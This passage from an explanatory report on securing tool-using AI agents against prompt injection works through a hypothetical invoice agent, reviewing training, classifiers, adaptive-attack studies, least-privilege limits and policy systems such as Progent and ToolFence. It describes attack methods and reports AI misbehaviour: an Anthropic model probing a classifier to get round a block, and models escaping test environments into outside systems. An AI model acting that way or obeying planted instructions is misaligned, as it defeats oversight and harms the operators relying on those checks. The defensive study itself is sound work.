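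Meta illustrates the choice with a hypothetical Email-Bot that can read a user's inbox and send messages. A spam email could make the bot collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The designer can let the bot read only emails from trusted senders, which keeps out the attacker's text. The designer can instead run the bot without access to real data, for example in a test environment. Or the designer can let the bot read everything but send new emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Each restriction blocks the attack at a different step but makes the bot less useful.

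The rule covers the payment path, which the trifecta does not. The invoice agent reads untrusted emails, has access to the payment system and can queue payments, so under the rule it should not run unsupervised. Email-Bot's first remedy, accepting email only from trusted senders, would work poorly here. The agent would ignore invoices from new suppliers, which are much of its work, and would still trust emails sent from a known supplier's hacked mailbox.

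Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected to that label, because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive-systems property was meant to cover any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without that property could still write and communicate, but only in places such as an isolated test environment, where its changes would do no serious damage. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

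The new label is more accurate, and Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule consistent. But the difficult part of the decision is now judging what counts as "sensitive". An operator who takes "sensitive" to mean secret might decide that the company's public order-status page is harmless because it contains nothing private, and let an agent that reads strangers' emails update it. An attacker could then tell every customer that their order had been cancelled. The operator has to consider what damage a change to each system could do, as well as what the system could reveal.

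*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents. Its world contained no private data, so the full trifecta could not arise and an inventory of secrets would have been empty. But the agents read one another's messages and had tools for committing crimes that changed the state of the world.

Other pairs can also cause harm. An agent that reads untrusted emails and private records but can take no action may tell an employee that a false account number is genuine, and the employee may send money to it. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the lesser harms that the rule does not address. Even without an attacker, an agent that reads only trusted text can make a mistake or exceed its task, as in the subscription example. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only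 the permissions its current task needs.

Counting properties within a single session leaves a less obvious gap. Suppose the company splits the invoice agent in two. One agent reads supplier emails and passes summaries to the other, which can access the purchase orders and the payment queue. Neither agent has all three properties if the company classes the summaries as trusted input, but an attacker's account number can still pass from a PDF into a summary and then into the queue. An agent's memory can create the same gap when one session stores a stranger's claim and a later session acts on it.

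Meta gives the principle needed to close this gap. It allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a session if the change stops an attack from getting all the way from untrusted input, through sensitive access, to a harmful action. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens them. The operator can apply the same condition to a path that runs through several agents or sessions. The divided invoice agent fails this condition because its payment path is still complete, with one extra step.

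## What training and filters can and cannot do

The company could leave the invoice agent's three dangerous paths open and try to make the agent harder to manipulate. The model's developer can train it to ignore planted instructions. The operator can mark supplier text as untrusted, screen it before the model reads it, and check each action before software carries it out. These defences are attractive because the agent keeps all its tools and permissions. But they only lower the chance that an attack works, so the operator has to judge whether the remaining chance is small enough.

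### Training the model

To train a model to rank instructions by source, developers reward it for following the instruction from the more authoritative source whenever two conflict. Over many examples, the model learns a tendency to do this with documents it has never seen.

Developers also train models on attacks that have worked. For its Atlas browser agent, OpenAI built a loop in which an attacking model writes text to plant, a simulator shows how the agent would react, and the attacker revises the text. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before and after the training, so its account doesn't show how much safer Atlas became.

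In Anthropic's July system card, the share of attacks that succeeded with thinking on and safeguards off fell from 7.03 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56 percent for Claude Opus 5 in coding, and from 7.14 to 0.54 percent in computer use. Training probably explains much of this, although a comparison of two finished models can't separate it from other changes. Cheaper models have improved too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

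A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. In the July tests, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45 percent of attempts when it was coding but 29.7 percent when it was using a browser.

A model trained to resist manipulated inputs may also ignore instructions it should follow. These false alarms are easy to miss because training produces no alerts. A programming agent may need to obey a project's configuration file, and the invoice agent may need to follow a customer's rules for submitting a form. Anthropic's attack success rates don't include these errors. An operator can look for them by giving the agent ordinary tasks that depend on instructions in files and checking whether it completes them.

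### Marking untrusted text

An operator can put each supplier email between special markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as information. David C notes that Microsoft found this kind of marking makes injection harder, and that even simple tags can help. Another method repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model is less likely to lose track of it. Both methods add only a few words to each prompt and never block an email, so they cause almost no false alarms.

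The weakness of written warnings is that they depend on how the model interprets the operator's wording. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested such warnings on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave an agent a made-up secret, told it to keep the secret confidential, and asked it to summarise a web page containing an attack. GPT-4o resisted all ten kinds of openly worded attack. When the researchers reworded the request for the secret, 31.9 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 38.1 percent when they removed the confidentiality rule, so the rule made little or no difference to the reworded attacks.

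A broader rule that forbade passing on the secret "in any form" stopped all 120 attacks. When the researchers removed that phrase but kept the list of specific forbidden behaviours, 48.8 percent of attacks succeeded. Both versions look sensible, and an operator could easily have chosen the weaker one.

### Screening what the agent reads

A classifier can check each text before the agent reads it and estimate how likely the text is to contain a planted instruction. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, software can remove the text, stop the task or warn the agent. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

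Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem because attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to machines on about eight web pages in every million, and most of those were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary page in a thousand would flag about 1,000 ordinary pages for every eight with such instructions. The invoice mailbox may attract more attacks than the average web page, but most of its mail will still be genuine. If the software deletes whatever the classifier flags, the company will lose invoices. If employees have to review all the flagged mail, they may soon start approving everything.

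In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers raised more false alarms than the other defences they tested. Many attacks that got past the classifiers did not look harmful, so a classifier strict enough to stop them would also block much more legitimate text. The researchers still consider classifiers useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

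A classifier can do better if its task is narrow. Rahman and Kim used GPT-4o mini to check only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 attack pages and none of the harmless ones, although many of the same attacks had worked on the larger GPT-4o while it was summarising. This suggests that a separate check can catch attacks that the working model misses. The researchers call the 100 percent detection rate an upper bound because they had told the classifier what to look for. The lack of false alarms is also unlikely to carry over to a supplier mailbox, where genuine emails constantly contain requests to send, confirm or pay something.

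Anthropic's probes helped much more in some of the July tests than in others. They cut the share of successful attempts by about two thirds on Opus 5 in coding, but by less than a third on Opus 4.8 in computer use, from 7.14 to 5.11 percent. On Mythos 5 in coding, successful attempts fell only from about 36 to 33 out of 8,000, which could be chance. An operator therefore can't assume that a filter will help one model as much as it helped another.

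All of these classifiers look for instructions. In tests by Choi and colleagues, one such classifier caught none of the attacks that planted false data. A false account number on an invoice would probably get through too.

### Checking what the agent does

A classifier on outgoing actions examines each tool call the model requests and decides whether it should run. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, combines such a classifier with the probes on incoming text, and by September 2026 it was the default permission mode.

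Checking actions is useful because the attacker has less control over how they look. An attacker can phrase a request in many ways, but a call that sends the contracts folder to an unknown address looks suspicious however the email was worded. The check is much weaker when the harmful action resembles the agent's normal work. A payment to a fraudulent account differs from a genuine one only in the account number, and the classifier can't recognise the wrong number unless it has the right one to compare it with.

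False alarms at this stage interrupt a task partway through, and the agent may try to get around them. During Anthropic's internal use of an early version of Opus 5, a classifier wrongly blocked a proposed code change. Anthropic reports that the model decided to run the classifier and test parts of its input to find out what had triggered the block and work around it. Attempts to get past classifiers or network restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored. No attacker was involved in this case, but a manipulated agent could do the same thing. The operator should keep the check where the agent can't run or change it.

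Checks that search outgoing requests for forbidden content also depend on recognising it. Rahman and Kim wrote a simple program that blocked any request containing the secret, then improved it to recognise several disguised forms. The improved version blocked all of those forms, but 33.3 percent of attacks using other forms, which the researchers had reserved for testing, still succeeded. The program used fixed rules, but a trained classifier can also miss forms that its developers did not anticipate.

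### The browser test of July 2026

The best result for these defences comes from a test that Anthropic reported in July 2026. Anthropic built 129 environments, none of which had appeared in the models' training, where an agent used a browser and was certain to see an attack by a professional tester. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether each attack had achieved its aim. Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, first without safeguards and then with auto mode. The results below are for models with thinking on.

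| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Environments broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode accounts for most of these impressive results. It reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from about 400 to one, and attacks on Mythos 5, which had failed almost a third of the time without it, to zero. The Decoder headlined its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but reported that Opus 5's zero depends on auto mode and that Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 when neither had safeguards.

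As in the coding tests, success rates varied widely between environments. All the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from 11 environments, where about 43 percent of attempts worked. Cowork always runs at least the probes for customers, so Anthropic included the unprotected test only to measure the model itself.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers of auto mode independently. If each layer missed 10 percent of attacks, 1 percent would pass both if the misses were unrelated, and 10 percent would if both layers missed the same attacks. Checking different things at different points should make shared misses less common. The browser results are consistent with that, but they don't show how either layer performed alone, so they can't confirm that the layers fail independently.

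The true rate may also be above zero. If attacks could succeed in 2 percent of environments like these, a sample of 129 would include none of them about 7 percent of the time. The test doesn't show how much legitimate work auto mode blocked either, which a company needs to know before deciding whether to use it.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with attacks revised to defeat each one. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

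Every kind of defence that works on the model or its text did badly against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. Two methods that emphasised trusted text or repeated the user's request had let through as little as 1 percent of a benchmark's standard attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, rose from 2 to 96 percent. Of the four classifiers that screen incoming text, three, including Google's commercial Model Armor, let through more than 90 percent of attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent.

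A more elaborate defence called MELON did only slightly better. It runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and treats any action that appears in both runs as a sign of attack. Automated attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95 percent of the time with that knowledge.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, an automated search for attacks succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. A developer who tests a defence only with automated attacks could therefore overestimate its strength.

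These percentages do not predict how often real attacks succeed. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and those facing classifiers could see each classifier's confidence score, which a stranger emailing a company normally can't see. The researchers did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They also used different tests for different defences, so the results don't show which defence is best.

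The paper is most useful as a warning about how people test defences. Meta SecAlign looked almost perfect against attackers who could not adapt, and its original result did not show that it would look almost useless against attackers who could.

The same problem may affect the browser test. Anthropic explained in its September card that it had developed its browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. If the July test used the same attacks, which seems likely, they had not been adapted to Opus 5. The zero would still be encouraging evidence of protection against attackers who reuse old attacks, but much weaker evidence of protection against someone who had practised against auto mode. Gray Swan's stronger attacker, which had practised, broke every coding scenario even with probes on. However, that test did not include auto mode's check on outgoing actions,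 so it doesn't show that the full combination would have failed.

The paper gives more reason for hope about continuous training than its main result suggests. In image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed in much the same way, but generating new attacks throughout training produced real resistance to the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's loop for Atlas is closer to this second method. OpenAI has not published success rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how well the method carries over to language models.

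### A fine-tuned defence compared with structural limits

Rahman and Kim compared a trained defence with limits on what the agent could do. They built an agent on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and again asked it to summarise a page while it held a made-up secret. They counted an attack as successful if the secret appeared in a request to an outside address.

With no separation between trusted and untrusted text, 21.2 percent of the reworded attacks succeeded. The rate was 38.8 percent when the page was in a separate input channel, and 32.5 percent with SecAlign, a version of the model trained to ignore instructions in that channel. These differences may be due to chance, because similar runs elsewhere in the study varied by about 13 percentage points, but none of the three setups came close to stopping the attacks. To check that SecAlign was working properly, the researchers also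 tried a standard attack of the kind it was designed to resist, which succeeded in all 20 trials against the ordinary model and in none against SecAlign.

Two structural limits each reduced the leaks to zero. One was an allow-list of destinations. The other split the agent in two, so that the part that read the page never held the secret and the part that could send requests never saw the page. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that these zeros follow from the design. An agent that can't contact an outside address can't leak a secret to one, whatever model it runs on. The zeros are therefore unsurprising, but the comparison does show that the trained defence failed to stop leaks that the limits make impossible.

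The study has important limits. The agent took only one step, the model was far weaker than current ones, and SecAlign was not designed for agents with tools. Rahman and Kim also found evidence that protections can work. When they tried some of the same reworded attacks on the ChatGPT product, none of 48 attempts succeeded, even though some had worked every time on GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. The researchers could not tell whether a filter, a different model or stricter instructions in the product stopped the attacks. They tested only whether ChatGPT would reveal the secret in its reply, so the result doesn't cover tools that send data elsewhere.

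### Are low success rates enough?

Boris Cherny of Anthropic, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". If attacks almost never work, a company might reasonably treat them as an ordinary business risk. Many useful defences fail some of the time. Spam filters let some spam through, and banks accept some card fraud because stopping all of it would mean refusing too many genuine purchases.

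OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and David C argued the same month that language models don't enforce a security boundary between instructions and data. Critics can argue from these claims that a low attack success rate doesn't protect against someone who keeps trying. Rahman and Kim provide figures for this argument. They wrote five versions of one attack on GPT-4o. The versions worked 52 percent of the time on average, but an attacker who tried three had a 96 percent chance of at least one success.

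The two sides disagree less than this suggests. OpenAI expects better training and faster responses to keep reducing the risk. David C recommends techniques that make attacks harder and objects mainly to products that claim to stop them altogether. Anthropic adds filters to its most resistant models instead of relying on training alone. In practice, they disagree about what an operator can safely let an agent do once these defences are in place.

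The argument about repeated attempts is strong, but it applies to some targets more than others. It assumes that some version of the attack works and that the attacker can find it. Rahman and Kim also wrote 13 attacks from scratch, and all 130 trials failed. Reusing an attack that had already worked was much easier than inventing one. Someone emailing the invoice agent may also learn nothing from a failed attempt, and David C adds that the failed tool calls an attacker causes while refining an attack can alert the operator. Rehearsing in private avoids most of that risk, but it works less well against a custom agent than against a product anyone can buy.

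Whether a low success rate is good enough depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. If 1,000 attacks reach the invoice agent in a year and one in 1,000 works, the company should expect about one successful attack. That may be acceptable if the worst result is a strange reply to a supplier, but not if the agent can send the largest payment the accounts system allows. The estimate could also become too low once attackers improve.

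The comparison with card fraud supports limits on the agent. Banks can tolerate imperfect fraud detection partly because spending limits and the ability to reverse many payments keep most individual losses small. The invoice agent has no such protection, because nothing checks its queue before the money leaves.

Agents with boundaries still need training and filters. If the company allows payments only to accounts it has already verified, a planted email can no longer trick the agent into paying a stranger, but it might still trick it into paying a genuine supplier twice. The boundary permits both payments, so unless the company adds another check, only the model's training and filters could prevent the second one.

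## Limiting what the agent can reach

An agent cannot misuse a permission it does not have, even if an attacker has manipulated it. If the invoice agent's account can't edit supplier records, no email can make the agent change a supplier's bank details, no matter how persuasive the email or how weak the model. The limit works even if the operator did not predict the attack and does not notice it.

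Mellafe Zuvic (2026) points out in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that this also holds for a poisoned model, since its harmful requests go through the same tools. The choice of model also matters less, because a limit on the tool blocks the attacker's action whichever model attempts it. In a test of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, cheaper models attempted that action in 60 percent of trials on average, compared with 19 percent for flagship models.

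Security engineers have long limited what programs can reach. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) cites a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder for two principles it applies to agents, least privilege and complete mediation. Complete mediation means checking every sensitive action when a program attempts it. Both principles are harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, because an agent's usefulness depends on working out its own steps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this tempts developers to give the agent a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. An operator can narrow that access one choice at a time, beginning with the account the agent uses.

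### An account of its own

The invoice agent logs in with an accounts clerk's credentials, so it can do everything the clerk can, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them took an action. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, says this kind of credential sharing is common and repeats an old mistake. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

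The company can create an account that lets the agent search the supplier mailbox, read purchase orders and add payments to the queue. The account doesn't give the agent access to the contracts folder or the function that edits supplier records, which it doesn't need for its work. If something goes wrong, the company can also switch off the agent without locking out the clerk.

This is easy because the invoice agent has a narrow job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that a dedicated identity with a specific scope is often hard to arrange for general-purpose agents. An assistant that both books travel and edits contracts needs either one account with broad access or software that switches it between several narrow accounts.

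### Credentials that expire

A credential is a secret that a program presents to a service to get access. Many agents use a static API key, a credential that works until somebody revokes it. NIST warns that such a key doesn't prove who is using it and is often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that organisations sometimes share one key among several agents. Anyone who copies a shared key gets the access of all those agents.

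The alternative is a token that expires soon and works only for a few operations on one service. NIST notes that standards such as OAuth 2.0 already support this, and that an extension can tie a token to the program that requested it, which in many cases makes a stolen token useless. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research designs that go further, deriving a short "lease" from the user's request and checking each tool call against it.

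Token expiry protects mainly against theft and forgotten access. It does little against an email that manipulates the agent mid-task, because the agent's token is still valid. The token's scope matters more in that case. A ten-minute token is much safer if it opens only one supplier's correspondence rather than the whole mailbox.

Services also need to check an agent's permissions each time the agent uses them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit one that should no longer apply.

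### Reading without writing

Many agent tools only look things up. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorted the 69 tools in AgentDojo by hand and counted 44 that only read the user's own data and 24 that change something or send something out. The remaining tool fetches web pages, so it can leak data through the addresses it requests.

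That paper's system lets the 44 local reading tools run unchecked, on the grounds that a manipulated read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. This is reasonable only if software checks that later step, because otherwise the agent could leak anything it has read into its context window.

Operators can also limit what a reading tool returns. The invoice agent needs the items, the price and the unpaid balance from a purchase order. If the tool returns only those fields from the company's data, the agent no longer sees the comments, which contain untrusted text that suppliers type into the portal.

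### Allow-lists and sandboxes

In Rahman and Kim's comparison, an allow-list of network destinations stopped every leak to an outside address. An allow-list can also cover email recipients. Mail software could send the invoice agent's replies only to the address in the supplier's record. The agent then could not reply to a stranger, or to a genuine new supplier until an employee added that supplier.

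The list of recipients doesn't prevent leaks by itself. A competitor of the printing firm may also be a supplier, so its address would be on the list and it could still ask for the printing firm's prices. Software has to keep other suppliers' prices from the agent by limiting the agent's searches to the supplier whose email it is handling and by starting each supplier's work with an empty context window.

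A sandbox, which isolates a program from other systems, matters most for agents that write and run code. NIST suggests one for agents on employees' own computers, where they would otherwise have all the permissions of the employee's account. A useful sandbox contains the files for the task and no stored credentials, and its network access is off or restricted to an allow-list.

The invoice agent doesn't need to run code, so the company shouldn't give it a tool for that. The company might still run the program that opens PDFs in a sandbox, because a malicious file can attack the program that reads it. The sandbox won't protect against a false account number printed on the invoice.

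### Spending and volume caps

A cap limits the damage from a bad payment but doesn't prevent it. The operator needs to set limits both per action and on the total. With a cap of $5,000 per payment and no daily limit, an agent could still send $500,000 in one night by queuing a hundred payments.

Caps work for data as well. If the agent normally opens 200 emails a day, a limit of 400 would rarely interrupt its work but would stop it from copying ten years of correspondence overnight.

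### Checking each tool call against a policy

Account permissions are usually coarse. They determine whether the agent may send messages at all, but often only one particular message is dangerous. A permission policy gives finer control because software checks every tool call, including its arguments, against a set of rules.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice sent by email. To do so, the agent must summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One rule lets the agent send Slack messages if the recipient is the user, and another lets it read the 20 latest emails.

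One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it tries to call the email-sending tool. No rule allows that tool, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent can then go on to post the summary.

Writing such rules by hand for every request would take too long, so Progent has a language model write them. The model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before any untrusted content has arrived. In the example, that policy allows only a search for Alice's email, because the agent hasn't read her list yet. The model then proposes updates as the agent gathers more information.

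Policy updates are the risky part, because the text that justifies a new permission arrives through the same channel as an attacker's text. Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements about the rules, to check whether the old policy already allowed every tool call the new one allows. If it did, the new policy takes effect automatically. Any other update needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. In the AgentDojo tests, 6 percent of updates needed approval. An organisation can also add fixed rules that the model can't override.

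With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that, when there was no attack, the agent completed 76.3 percent of tasks with Progent and 79.4 percent without it. Under attack, Progent raised the completion rate from 54.0 to 61.3 percent, presumably because the agent often returns to its task after the attacker's action is blocked. On ASB, another benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent.

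Those figures come from tests in which every update was approved, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Progent enforces its rules mechanically, so the attacks that succeeded were ones the rules allowed. On ASB, most of these attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

Mellafe Zuvic argues against letting a model set its own limits at all, because text that corrupts the agent's request could also corrupt the rule that should catch it. Progent's solver addresses much of this objection, since a manipulated update can't widen the policy without approval. The solver doesn't help if the first policy was too wide or if the approver says yes to everything. The company with the invoice agent can avoid the problem, because the job hardly changes from day to day and an employee can write the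 rules once. A general assistant probably needs something like Progent.

It is also unclear how well these results would hold up against a determined attacker. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that researchers have tested such systems mostly against fixed sets of attacks. The same kind of testing had made the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke look strong. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for defences on open-ended tasks, acknowledges that its own attacks are relatively weak against the latest models.

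Narisetty and colleagues then attacked Progent themselves, using a small open-weight model as the agent. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack they wrote to get around it succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one attack template on a weak model.

A better test would exclude the model's own resistance to manipulation from the result. *Sapien* (2026), which presents another policy system, does this by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent and can request any tool call. An operator can do the same with little effort by sending forbidden requests directly to the tools and checking that each one fails.

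### A permitted tool with an attacker's value

A rule that lets an agent use a payment tool gives little protection if an attacker can choose which account gets paid. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised. They may check that an account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number would pass that check too.

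In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain's default code carried out a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker. Mellafe Zuvic's control blocked the same request because the attacker's account wasn't on a list of verified accounts. The audit covered particular versions of the toolkits, and developers can add such a check. But a company that installs one of these toolkits and changes nothing should assume that its agent can send payments to unverified accounts.

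Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) designed *ToolFence* around this gap. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill, and that company is BillPay. The rule allows the agent to use the payment tool once, to send $100 to BillPay. If a planted message leads the agent to try to send $100 to somebody called Mallory, ToolFence refuses because the recipient is wrong, even though the tool and the amount are right. It also refuses a second payment to BillPay, because the agent has already made the one payment allowed.

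For each tool argument, a rule can set an exact value, require the value to come from a named field in a named tool's output, or let the agent choose. A language model writes the rules using only the user's request and tool descriptions that the operator has reviewed. If the agent later needs a permission that the rules omit, a separate model decides whether to grant it. Each permission applies to only one task, so a note in the agent's memory about a supposed earlier approval has no effect.

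ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2 percent to zero when the agent used Alibaba's Qwen3-max as its model. The agent completed 64.3 percent of ordinary tasks with the defence and 66.3 percent without it. The average time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds in a subset of 200 runs.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, this time on ASB with a different model. Without the checks on values, the attack success rate rose from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. Without the ability to grant missing permissions, that rate hardly changed, but the agent completed only 35.8 percent of its tasks under attack, compared with 40.1 percent with no defence. A policy that is too rigid can therefore prevent more work than the attacks do.

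### The invoice agent with limits in place

The simplest way for the company to protect payments is to remove the account number from the payment tool's inputs. The agent supplies an invoice number and a purchase order, and ordinary code looks up the account in the supplier's record. The code also rejects any payment above the order's unpaid balance and any second payment for the same invoice.

| Path | Limits | What an attacker might still achieve |
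|---|---|---|
| Payment | Account taken from the supplier's record; amount within the order's unpaid balance; one payment per invoice; daily cap | A real supplier gets paid for goods it never delivered |
| Leak | Searches limited to one supplier; replies only to the address on record; fixed format for payment references | Someone who controls a supplier's mailbox learns that supplier's own prices |
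| Record | No permission to edit supplier records | The agent passes on a false account number and an employee enters it |

These limits completely close the record path through the agent. They also close the payment path to strangers and stop the leak path from exposing one supplier's data to another. The remaining harm mostly resembles fraud that the company already faced when a clerk did the work.

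The limits also block some legitimate work. The agent can't pay a new supplier, accept a genuine change of bank details or settle an invoice that exceeds its order. Employees have to handle those cases, and if there are many of them, the agent may save much less time than the company hoped.

### How limits fail

Permissions tend to accumulate because someone adds access for a special job and nobody removes it afterwards. NIST calls this "entitlements creep". Agents make it worse because they use permissions they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a test with 544 scenarios, where 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 percent of cases.

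Strict limits can also cause an agent's access to grow. If an agent keeps failing at legitimate work, the people who depend on it will ask for wider access and usually get it. *Authorization Architectures* therefore recommends measuring wrongly refused actions and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented. A company could review these refusals each month and remove any permissions the agent hasn't used.

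A permitted destination may pass data on to somewhere else. In EchoLeak, data could leave through a Microsoft service that the browser's rules trusted. The same problem arises whenever outsiders can have accounts on an approved site. For example, if an allow-list includes a file-sharing service, the agent can upload to an attacker's folder as well as the company's, unless the rule specifies the account.

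Some rules are too broad to restrict anything important. Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorised tool calls, and a rule that specified only which tool the agent could use let through 89 percent of them. The researchers had added many calls that reused a permission or used it at the wrong stage of the task, so the 89 percent figure doesn't predict how many real attacks would get through. When the rules also covered the source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses, 5 of the 285 calls got through.

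All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. ToolFence didn't block the account because it came from the user, who was entitled to supply it. An employee who pastes a fraudster's "new bank details" into a request would create the same problem, which is a good reason to take account numbers from a verified record instead.

ToolFence was least effective against long attacks that spread their text over several records, so that each harmful step looked like a necessary part of the job. With Qwen3-max, it reduced their success rate from 76.3 percent to 29.4 percent. The model that reviews missing permissions sometimes granted too much. An operator with a predictable task can switch off these grants, so that the agent fails when it lacks a permission.

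The checking software can also have gaps. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its tools, but it then can't check calls to tools built into the agent. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's control let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because the comparison with the spending limit didn't catch it. The corrected version accepts only a real number between zero and the limit.

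Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had left test environments and entered outside systems, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Because a sandbox's settings don't prove that it works, someone should try to reach forbidden systems from inside it before the agent runs there, and again whenever the network or the agent's tools change.

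## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Fixed limits suit the invoice agent, whose job is narrow. A general assistant needs wider permissions, and a stranger's text can still influence which permitted action it takes. Several designs remove most of this influence by keeping untrusted content out of the context window of the model that chooses the actions. That model can still pass an amount or a date from an email from one tool to another, but without reading it.

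### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

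Suppose an employee asks for a summary of the printing firm's latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it in a variable (a named slot in memory) and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model then has the controller pass the variable's contents to the quarantined model for summarising. The controller stores the summary in a second variable and shows it to the employee when the privileged model requests this. An instruction planted in the email might ruin the summary, but it can't trigger a payment, because only the privileged model has the payment tool and it never reads the instruction.

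Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice", "complaint" and "other". The controller can check that the answer is one of them and then show it to the privileged model, since a category name can't contain an attacker's instruction.

Willison still called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant much harder to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also fails when a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, because the privileged model treats all user input as trusted.

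*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the more general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six patterns that follow this principle, including Willison's. In the simplest, the model picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees the results. In another, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks such an agent to email today's schedule to their boss, text in a calendar entry can change what the email says but can't add an action or change the recipient.

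In a third pattern, a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. If the agent is searching many files for this month's invoices, the worst a malicious file can do is be wrongly counted as one. A fourth pattern protects against the user's own words by deleting them from the context window once the agent has turned them into a database query. In the most flexible pattern, the agent writes a program before it reads anything, and ordinary software runs the program.

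### CaMeL

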